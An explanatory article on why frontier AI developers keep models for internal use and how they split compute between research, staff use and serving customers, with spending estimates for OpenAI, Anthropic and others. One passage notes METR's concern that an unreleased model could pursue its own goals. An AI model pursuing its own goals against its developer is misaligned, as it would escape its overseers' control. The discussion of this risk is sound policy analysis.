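# Internal use versus public release of frontier AI models: the economic incentives and where the compute goes

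## What is internal deployment, and how does it differ from public release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies build such models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Once a new model works, its developer can sell access to it, run it for its own staff, do both, or hold it back and sell a smaller model instead. Internal deployment means making a model available only within the organisation that developed it. Public release means making it available to the general public or to any paying customer. Limited release falls between the two, with the developer giving selected outside organisations access to a model that the public cannot use.

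### One stock of chips, several uses

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and training is the computation that sets or adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, a developer runs vast amounts of text, images and other data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for solving mathematics problems correctly. Post-training generally needs less computation than pre-training but much more human labour.

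Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Every question to a chatbot requires inference, and so does every step an AI agent takes. An agent is a program in which a model pursues a goal using tools such as a web browser. Developers measure and price inference in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In 2026 Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for its model Claude Opus 5, according to the newsletter issue *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. At those prices, a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 3.5 cents. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use far more tokens per question.

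Compute is short for computing capacity, which people measure in chips, hours of chip time, arithmetic operations or money. Outsiders find it hard to track how a company uses its compute because the same chips can do both training and inference. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that frontier companies give their employees massive clusters of chips on which to train and serve models. A cluster that answers customers' questions this week can test a new training method next week, or run coding agents for the company's own engineers. The chips are not fully interchangeable, since the largest training runs need thousands of chips with fast links between them and much inference does not. Over a span of months, though, using more chips for one purpose leaves a developer with fewer for others.

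Serving compute is what a developer uses to run models for customers and free users. Research compute goes to experiments, data generation and training. Internal inference is what the developer uses to run models for its own staff, agents and research. In practice, research compute and internal inference overlap. When a developer has a model attempt a million programming problems and then trains on the successful attempts, most of the computation is inference, though its purpose is training.

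### From the training run to the public

Internal use often starts before training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's documentation, that the company's staff began using provisional versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training, and that use spread over time. OpenAI also used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 internally. Public release can come much later. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and Stix and colleagues report that it finished Voice Engine, a speech-generation system, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024.

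Developers test their own models, and some let outside organisations test them too, traditionally in the run-up to a public release. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that some of this testing should happen earlier, so that developers check for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use a model widely. Anthropic later did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, setting aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's behaviour before wide internal use. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that outside testers sometimes have days instead of weeks to do their work, and that they often share a single connection to the model with a cap on how much they can use it.

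A developer can give outsiders access to a model in several ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options, and observes that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first. In a hosted release, the developer keeps the model on machines it controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. A hosted model takes up the developer's own or rented chips every time a customer uses it, whereas people who download an open-weight model can run it on theirs. The developer can also switch off a hosted model later, but it cannot recall parameters it has published.

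A model can stop at any point along this path. Sometimes its release is only delayed. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that the company would not release it for months. Other systems are never released. Google has a coding assistant, trained on its proprietary data, that only its employees can use, and Meta built a tool for writing software tests that it ran only on its own platforms. A system can be internal simply because it is fitted to one company's code, so neither example shows a company hiding its most capable model. Safe Superintelligence is a stronger case, at least in intention, because the start-up says it plans to build a single product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that any models it makes along the way will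 very likely stay inside the company.

### What counts as internal

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Access may last a few weeks or the system's whole working life, so the definition covers both a model that staff use before its release and one that is never released. Meta's safety framework has nearly the same wording. Kwon and Casper (2026) adopt the definition in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and add that the system must already be operating and doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development.

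Because Apollo's definition includes the word "exclusively", it leaves out a model that a developer sells to the public and also uses to write the code that trains its successor. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too narrow. They would call a model internally deployed whenever it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can buy it. They prefer the term "unreleased" for a model that only the developer can access. Their definition is better for considering what a model might do to a company's systems, because the danger remains when the model also goes on sale. Apollo's narrower definition is useful for the economics, because a model on sale brings in revenue and an exclusive one does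 not. Under either definition, the compute a developer uses to run models for its own staff is internal inference.

The same underlying model can also behave quite differently inside the company than it does in public. Kwon and Casper note that public versions come with training to refuse harmful requests, content filters and metered access. Inside the company, researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a model may be able to read proprietary code or launch training runs. Public versions also have to stay fairly stable because customers build products on them, while a developer can change an internal version daily. Outsiders can mostly only guess how much any particular company's internal versions differ in these ways. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is no public evidence on what internal systems are allowed to access.

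The internal use that attracts the most attention is AI research automation, in which AI systems do work that human AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set goals for the company of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Stix and colleagues also base their economic argument on this use, saying that a developer might one day gain more from automating its own research than from selling access.

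### How the question arose

In late 2024, people began to suspect that developers were holding models back, and much of the suspicion concerned Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had promised and then stopped mentioning on its website. In a Bloomberg report reproduced on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2024), the company attributed the removal to marketing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still planned a release but would not commit to a timetable. Commenters on AI forums wondered whether the model had disappointed or was too expensive to serve. In December, however, the analysts Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws*, as quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that the company had used it to generate training data and reward signals for a smaller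 one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Amodei, who was in a position to know, flatly denied part of this in January 2025, writing that no larger or more expensive model had played any role in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His denial leaves open whether Anthropic ever completed a Claude 3.5 Opus and kept it internal.

OpenAI's new reasoning models, o1 and o3, had meanwhile given people on forums a more general reason to expect models to be withheld. In a comment that Willison (2025) reposted on 16 January, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for the next one. Each time o1 reached a right answer after many false starts, OpenAI could cut out the dead ends and train o3 on the clean version. If so, OpenAI would have to divide its chips between serving customers and developing the next model. Gwern was inferring this from outside the company,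 without internal figures, but the mechanism was plausible enough that people kept discussing it.

METR published its piece on internal use the next day, and Apollo Research's primer followed in April. Both were mainly about safety. METR worried that, even before release, a model could be stolen, be misused by insiders or pursue its own goals. Apollo also gave economic and strategic reasons why a company might stop releasing its best systems.

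### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who discuss internal deployment often confuse three claims: that most of a developer's compute goes to research, that a large amount of it runs models for internal use, and that developers withhold their best models from the public. Any one of these can be true without the others. The following example uses three invented developers, with percentages showing how each divides its compute.

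| Developer | Experiments, data generation and training | Running models for its own staff | Serving customers | Is its best model on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70% | 5% | 25% | Yes |
| Birch | 20% | 35% | 45% | Yes |
| Cedar | 20% | 2% | 78% | No |

Alder spends most of its compute on research and sells each new model as soon as it is ready. Its staff hardly use AI. Birch runs models for its own engineers on a large scale, but they are the same models its customers buy. Cedar reserves its best model for a small team, whose use takes up 2% of its chips, and sells the public a smaller model made by distillation. Distillation means training one model (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). Only Cedar withholds a model from the public, and it also devotes the most compute to customers.

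Company accounts add to the confusion because they usually combine internal inference with research. On that basis Alder would report 75% and Birch 55%, and a reader could fairly say that both use more than half their compute for "research and development", without being able to tell that most of Birch's share comes from staff using finished models. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish the proportion of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models and the proportion that runs on others, averaged over a month. They acknowledge that these numbers could give away a company's research strategy, and that a visible shift of compute towards internal use could push competitors to do the same.

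The claim about withholding should also specify a length of time. Throughout those six months before GPT-4 came out, OpenAI had a better model than the public did, and something similar is true of almost any developer that tests a model before selling it. During such a period, outsiders can't tell a six-month wait for testing from a decision never to sell unless they know how capable the internal model is, how long it has been in use and why it hasn't been released. They can't learn any of this from a spending figure. They have begun to get information on at least the capability of internal models. In early 2026 four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest in-house models. Charnock and colleagues describe the result as the first assessment of the risks of internal use to cover several companies.

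## How do developers divide compute between research and customers?

Outsiders can roughly estimate how a developer divides its chips between research and customers from its spending figures. Such figures now cover more than one year for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's are more trustworthy because they come mostly from documents it had to file before selling shares in the United States, while journalists reported OpenAI's.

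### OpenAI

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including training, and $1.8 billion on inference. It based this on reports in The Information and The New York Times, whose journalists had seen documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The last figure was only part of what OpenAI had paid, because the company amortised the cost, spreading it over several years' accounts. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between training and research.

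On these figures, research took 74% of OpenAI's compute spending. The two-year schedule is a guess, but research's share would still be 69% with no adjustment and 77% with a three-year schedule. The documents' reliance on projections for the last quarter of the year is a bigger concern. Epoch is reassured mainly because the numbers fit what else is known about OpenAI. The company took in around $3.7 billion in 2024 and was widely reported to be losing a lot of money, and spending $1.8 billion of that revenue on inference would leave a believable margin of about 50%.

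By 2025, OpenAI split its compute spending roughly evenly between research and customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's cloud spending that year at $16.3 billion, including about $8 billion for research. Its spending on research compute grew by about 60% from 2024, while its spending on inference more than quadrupled.

The figures for both years probably understate how much compute goes to running OpenAI's models for customers. Microsoft runs those models on its own chips for products such as Copilot, and Epoch thinks OpenAI's figures leave those chips out. As a high estimate, they might equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them all as serving customers would raise the share of compute used for that purpose in 2025 from about 50% to 60%.

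### Anthropic

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and amended it in November. It reports the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure, and its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds an estimate of what free users consume and treats the rest of the spending as training, research and internal use.

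| | First half of 2025 | Share | First half of 2026 | Share | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | 100% | $8.95bn | 100% | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02bn | 44% | $2.38bn | 27% | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | 5% | $0.64bn | 7% | Tom's Hardware (estimate) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | 52% | $5.93bn | 66% | Tom's Hardware (estimate) |

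The first set of shares adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Tom's Hardware treats 27% as a ceiling on the share for paying customers, presumably because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. With free users included, the ceiling on the share for serving was 34% in the first half of 2026, down from 49% a year earlier. The remainder grew almost fivefold over the same period.

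Anthropic's filing also provides a check on estimates based on press reports. Before the company published its accounts, Epoch AI had estimated its 2025 spending from an article in The Information, which reported $4.1 billion for training and a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. That margin implies that serving cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, for a total of $6.8 billion. The prospectus put compute and infrastructure for the year at $7.33 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), so Epoch's total was about 7% too low. This gives some reason to trust the OpenAI figures, which are based on similar reporting, but it doesn't show whether journalists got OpenAI's split right.

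### Chinese developers, Google and Meta

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Based on these accounts, Epoch reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year.

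| Developer and period | Compute spending | Research and internal use | Serving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8bn | 74% | 26% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3bn | about 50% | about 50% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8bn | 60% | 40% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95bn | at least 66% | at most 34% | Company filing and Tom's Hardware |
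| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $0.18bn | 79% | 21% | Epoch AI, from company accounts |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $0.19bn | 95% | 5% | Epoch AI, from company accounts |

The rows are not fully comparable. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing and counts all the revenue as its own. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, at least until 2026, OpenAI paid nothing for the computing and booked only 20% of the revenue.

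The split is harder to estimate for Google and Meta because their AI laboratories share chips with the rest of the company. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes chips rented to outside customers, including Anthropic, and businesses' use of Google's Gemini models. Epoch guesses that work connected with Google DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total, with a range of 32% to 67%.

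Splitting DeepMind's share between research and serving takes even more guesswork. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that it describes as mainly shared AI research, but which also covers staff, legal and charitable costs. Epoch takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had around a million H100 equivalents for research at the end of the year. (An H100 equivalent is as much computing capacity as one of Nvidia's H100 chips has on paper.) Epoch's central estimate for all of DeepMind's work is about 1.6 million, which would put research at a little over 60%. But the total could plausibly be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so that percentage deserves little weight.

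At Meta, much of the competition for chips comes from recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and ads people see. Early in 2025, Meta said most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, and some analysts thought recommenders were using 50–60% of its chips. Epoch estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds frontier models, has roughly half of Meta's working chips, with a range of 33% to 80%, but says the estimate is rough. Meta doesn't publish hard numbers on how it allocates compute, so the division's total is uncertain, and the split between research and serving is even more so.

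Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of total capacity at the end of 2025: 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI's estimate is the firmest of the first four, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic's is based largely on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a rival that might well have got it wrong. SpaceXAI's parent has since rented many of its chips to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

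### What research compute pays for

Final training runs, the long runs that produce a new model, used a minority of research compute at all three companies for which Denain and Wu (2026) had data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, they found that final runs for released models took 9.6% of research compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much on research as either Chinese company, so the pattern isn't limited to very large developers.

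They took each company's research bill from its accounts or, for OpenAI, from the press, then estimated the cost of training the models it released about three months later. Where they knew roughly how many arithmetic operations a run had needed, they converted these to money:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 25% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the low end of Epoch's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, therefore needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 each. For GPT-4.5, a much larger model, Epoch knew more about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it instead assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s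 ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The low values give a cost of $130 million and the high values give $1.2 billion. Epoch estimated that all of OpenAI's final runs in the period cost around $500 million.

Developers spend the rest of the money working out what to train. They test ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at larger scales, generate synthetic training data and run trials to catch problems before they commit a whole cluster. They pay to test the ideas that fail as well as the ones they use in the final run. Some also train large models that they never release. Meta, for example, never released Llama 4 Behemoth, which it trained on 32,000 H100s in the largest run it disclosed in 2025.

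A company some way behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. When Denain and Wu exclude the Hailuo family, that share drops to about 12%.

These figures are also shares of spending. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, while researchers debug code or wait for the next job, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the money. I don't expect this to turn a tenth of spending into a majority of operations, because utilisation would have to be about nine times higher in final runs than in experiments.

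### Why the serving share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic

Serving rose from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. At Anthropic, serving's share fell from as much as 49% in the first half of 2025 to no more than 34% a year later, even with free users included. The periods barely overlap, so some of the contrast may reflect changes across the industry in 2026, and OpenAI's share may also have fallen since 2025. Differences in accounting don't explain the contrast, since adding Microsoft's chips would raise OpenAI's serving share in both years.

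Cheaper serving accounts for part of Anthropic's fall. In the first half of 2025, the company spent 88 cents on serving paying customers for every dollar of revenue. A year later it spent 15 cents, as revenue had grown 14-fold and the cost of serving only 2.3-fold. Some of this gain may have come from better prices or from a shift towards customers who pay more per token, and the totals don't show how much came from technical improvements. Anthropic has kept making its models more efficient. It says Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through both lower prices and greater efficiency.

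At OpenAI, serving costs seem to have grown faster than sales. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion. If half of its compute went to inference, OpenAI spent a little over 60 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, up from about 49 cents in 2024. One likely reason is that OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing. By comparison, free access took at most 7% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026.

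A company that serves customers more cheaply can use the chips it saves for research or to serve more customers, and Anthropic apparently had more customers to serve. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes a passage of its filing in which the company says it has consistently operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute". Tom's Hardware takes this to mean that a shortage of chips, as well as efficiency, held serving costs down. A shortage limits the total number of chips, but Anthropic still chooses how to divide them. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company runs its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. If Anthropic had kept its serving share at 49%, it would have spent about $1.4 billion more on serving customers in the first half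 of 2026. It put that money into research and internal use instead, while customers were asking for more compute.

The shortage exists partly because developers have to order capacity long before they know how much they will need. Amodei has said that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). That risk gives a developer reason to order cautiously. Anthropic's total revenue per dollar of compute spending, including research compute, rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company explains the rise by noting that it had bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the supply of chips stayed on that schedule when sales surged.

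Those contracts explain revenue per compute dollar well, but not the falling share of compute that goes to serving customers. When demand surges and the number of chips stays the same, customers' share should grow unless the company protects its research. Early contracts would favour research only if the capacity arrived before the customers did. That may have happened for a few weeks around the start of a large contract, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's account of a persistent shortage.

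In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had to buy about half its compute, or $5.0 billion, through short-term deals at significantly higher prices. Its compute spending rose 77% from the second quarter, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, according to unaudited figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue per dollar of compute therefore fell to about $1.72. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million, but adding that back raises the ratio only to $1.78. Most of the drop came from higher compute spending, either because chips cost more or because more of them did work that brought in no immediate revenue.

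The evidence suggests that Anthropic's serving costs fell substantially relative to its prices and that the company gave most of its additional compute to research. It may not keep doing so, because it will need many more customers to pay for its commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases by 10 November.

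### Why a large research share needn't mean large internal deployment

Z.ai devotes 95% of its compute to research, the highest share of the six entries in the comparison, and it publishes most of its models. Its research share is high because it had few customers to serve, with only $27 million of revenue in the first half of 2025. OpenAI also devoted about three-quarters of its compute to research in 2024, when AI agents could do far less of its engineers' work than they can now.

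Models in training also use inference to work through practice problems, so a company could use most of its research chips for inference even if its employees hardly used AI tools.

Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026. If final training runs took the same share of that as at OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax, they cost between about $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion, leaving $4.6 billion to $5.4 billion for experiments, data generation and staff use of Claude. The value of staff use at list prices overtook Anthropic's monthly personnel costs in April, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). But list prices include a large margin over the cost of the chips, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that remainder went on staff use.

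## How much compute runs models for the developer's own use?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both valued their own staff's AI use at what a customer would have paid for the same tokens. According to Anthropic's amended share-offering documents, this value overtook the company's monthly personnel expenses in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

Neither figure measures compute. If an engineer's agents read 20 million tokens and write 1 million in a day using Claude Opus 5, that day's use is worth $125 at 2026 list prices. Nobody pays the $125, and running the chips costs much less. The comparison with pay also understates pay. Business Standard notes that Anthropic left stock-based compensation out of its personnel expenses, and shares are a large part of what AI companies pay their researchers.

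The growth figure comes without a starting value. A quantity that doubles every month for eight months grows 256-fold, so Anthropic's internal use roughly doubled each month on average, perhaps from a tiny base. The value of that use can also rise faster than the number of tokens if staff switch to a model with a higher price per token. Unreleased models have no customer price, so the company has to choose one. That choice could matter a good deal here, because METR found that unreleased models were behind Anthropic's recent productivity gains, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

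### From list price to computing cost

Turning a list-price value into a share of compute takes two steps:

computing cost = list-price value × (1 − margin)

internal share = computing cost ÷ total compute spending

Anthropic's serving costs were 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, which implies a margin of 85% after paying for computing. At that rate, the engineer's $125 of tokens cost about $19 to produce. The margin on internal use may be different. Some customers get discounts, which would push the cost per dollar of list price below 15 cents, while a large unreleased model might cost more than 15 cents to run per dollar of its assigned price.

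Suppose that Anthropic's personnel expenses came to $120 million in April, or $30,000 for each of 4,000 employees. Both inputs are invented, though the headcount is plausible because Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If Anthropic's internal use of Claude was worth as much as its payroll at list prices, it would have cost $18 million to run at an 85% margin. That is about 1% of the roughly $1.9 billion a month Anthropic was spending on compute that quarter.

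September is harder to estimate because most of the 250-fold growth could have come either before or after April. The calculation below uses the third quarter's average compute spending of $3.3 billion a month, and a 60% margin as a less favourable alternative.

| Illustrative case | Monthly value at list prices | Share of compute at 85% margin | Share of compute at 60% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
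| April | $0.12bn | 1% | 3% |
| September, if use had already grown 100-fold by April | $0.3bn | 1% | 4% |
| September, if use doubled every month | $3.8bn | 17% | 47% |

Given these two disclosures, internal use could therefore have taken anywhere from a negligible share to nearly half of Anthropic's compute in September. The bottom row looks too high for staff use alone. It implies an average of about $24,000 of tokens a day per employee, including salespeople, while only about a tenth of OpenAI's researchers used that much in October. Either growth slowed after April, or Anthropic counts large automated jobs, such as generating training data, as internal use.

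The estimate for the first half of the year is less uncertain. If internal use doubled every month, it would have cost about $140 million from January to June at an 85% margin, just over 2% of the $5.93 billion that went to research and internal use together. Doubling the assumed payroll and using the 60% margin raises that share to about 13%. So Anthropic's large research share in that period probably didn't come from employees using finished models, unless their use jumped far more in May and June than steady growth implies.

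The percentage of Anthropic's chip-hours used each month to run finished models on internal requests would settle the question. This figure would have to exclude inference run during training, which would otherwise make up most of it. Anthropic must already keep some count of internal tokens to price them, so it could presumably calculate the percentage.

### What Claude does inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff use Claude to write and review code, run experiments, generate and process training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits. An agent that rewrites a function uses little compute beyond its own tokens, but one that launches a training experiment may use a few dollars' worth of tokens to start a job that occupies hundreds of chips for a day. That job counts as research compute, so internal inference can take a small share of the chips even when agents start the jobs that run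 on many of the others.

The figures on code are the most detailed. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged. In September it wrote more than 90% of contributions, according to the filing.

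The amount of code merged per engineer has risen even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, the average was more than 45 times the 2024 volume. The two multiples may not be comparable, since the first describes a typical engineer and the second is an average, which a few very heavy users can pull up. Even so, the more than fivefold difference between consecutive quarters probably doesn't mean that engineers achieved five times as much.

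Anthropic warned in June that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also said it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. Staff therefore have one less reason to write unnecessary code, but agents can still produce more than a job needs.

Claude's true share of Anthropic's code is probably higher than the published one. If engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. With 45 times the volume and a 90% share, the remainder would be 4.5 times as much. Engineers who now spend their time directing agents are surely not typing more than they used to. Anthropic's explanation is that its system for attributing code has gaps, and that the remainder includes code that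 other software generates automatically. A rise from 80% to 90% is therefore a poor measure of how much more work Claude is doing.

In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. Claude also reviews proposed code changes before they go in, and Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

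Claude is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. In a test that Anthropic repeats for each new model, Claude must speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so a 52-fold result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster.

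Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. At that price, a company that spends $3.3 billion a month on compute could run a thousand such projects for about 0.5% of one month's spending.

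### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI publishes usage per researcher instead of a company total. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) put the median researcher's use at more than $600 a day at list prices by mid-August, and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. By October the median had reached $2,400 and the 90th percentile $23,000, according to the November instalment. The median had quadrupled in about two months, a similar pace to Anthropic's average for the year.

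These percentiles set a lower limit on the average. A tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and another 40% used at least $2,400, so the mean was at least about $3,260 even if everyone else used nothing. It could be much higher, because a few people running dozens of agents can use more than hundreds of lighter users combined. An outsider would need the true mean, the number of researchers, OpenAI's margin and the use of agents by everyone outside the research organisation to convert these figures into a share of compute.

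OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. As recently as May, agents had been running for less time in total than people worked. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the October figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Calendar days include weekends, so this would be about eight agent-workdays for each working day in a five-day week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that users at the 99th percentile among its staff were already running more than 60 hours of agent work a day in June.

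In a survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The 30% measures how much researchers value agents, not how much compute agents use. Researchers might value them that highly even if agents used only 2% of the chips. The answers were hypothetical and came from 101 employees, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

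### The automated intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first of Sam Altman's two goals, an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had called the timetable only "plausible" when he announced it in October 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

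Whether OpenAI's own data support this depends on how much help "under human direction" allows. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. A system that usually fails to finish a day's work alone will not reliably finish several days' work without help. In the six months before the September announcement, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But human interns need help too, and OpenAI never promised an automated one that could work unsupervised. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would already choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

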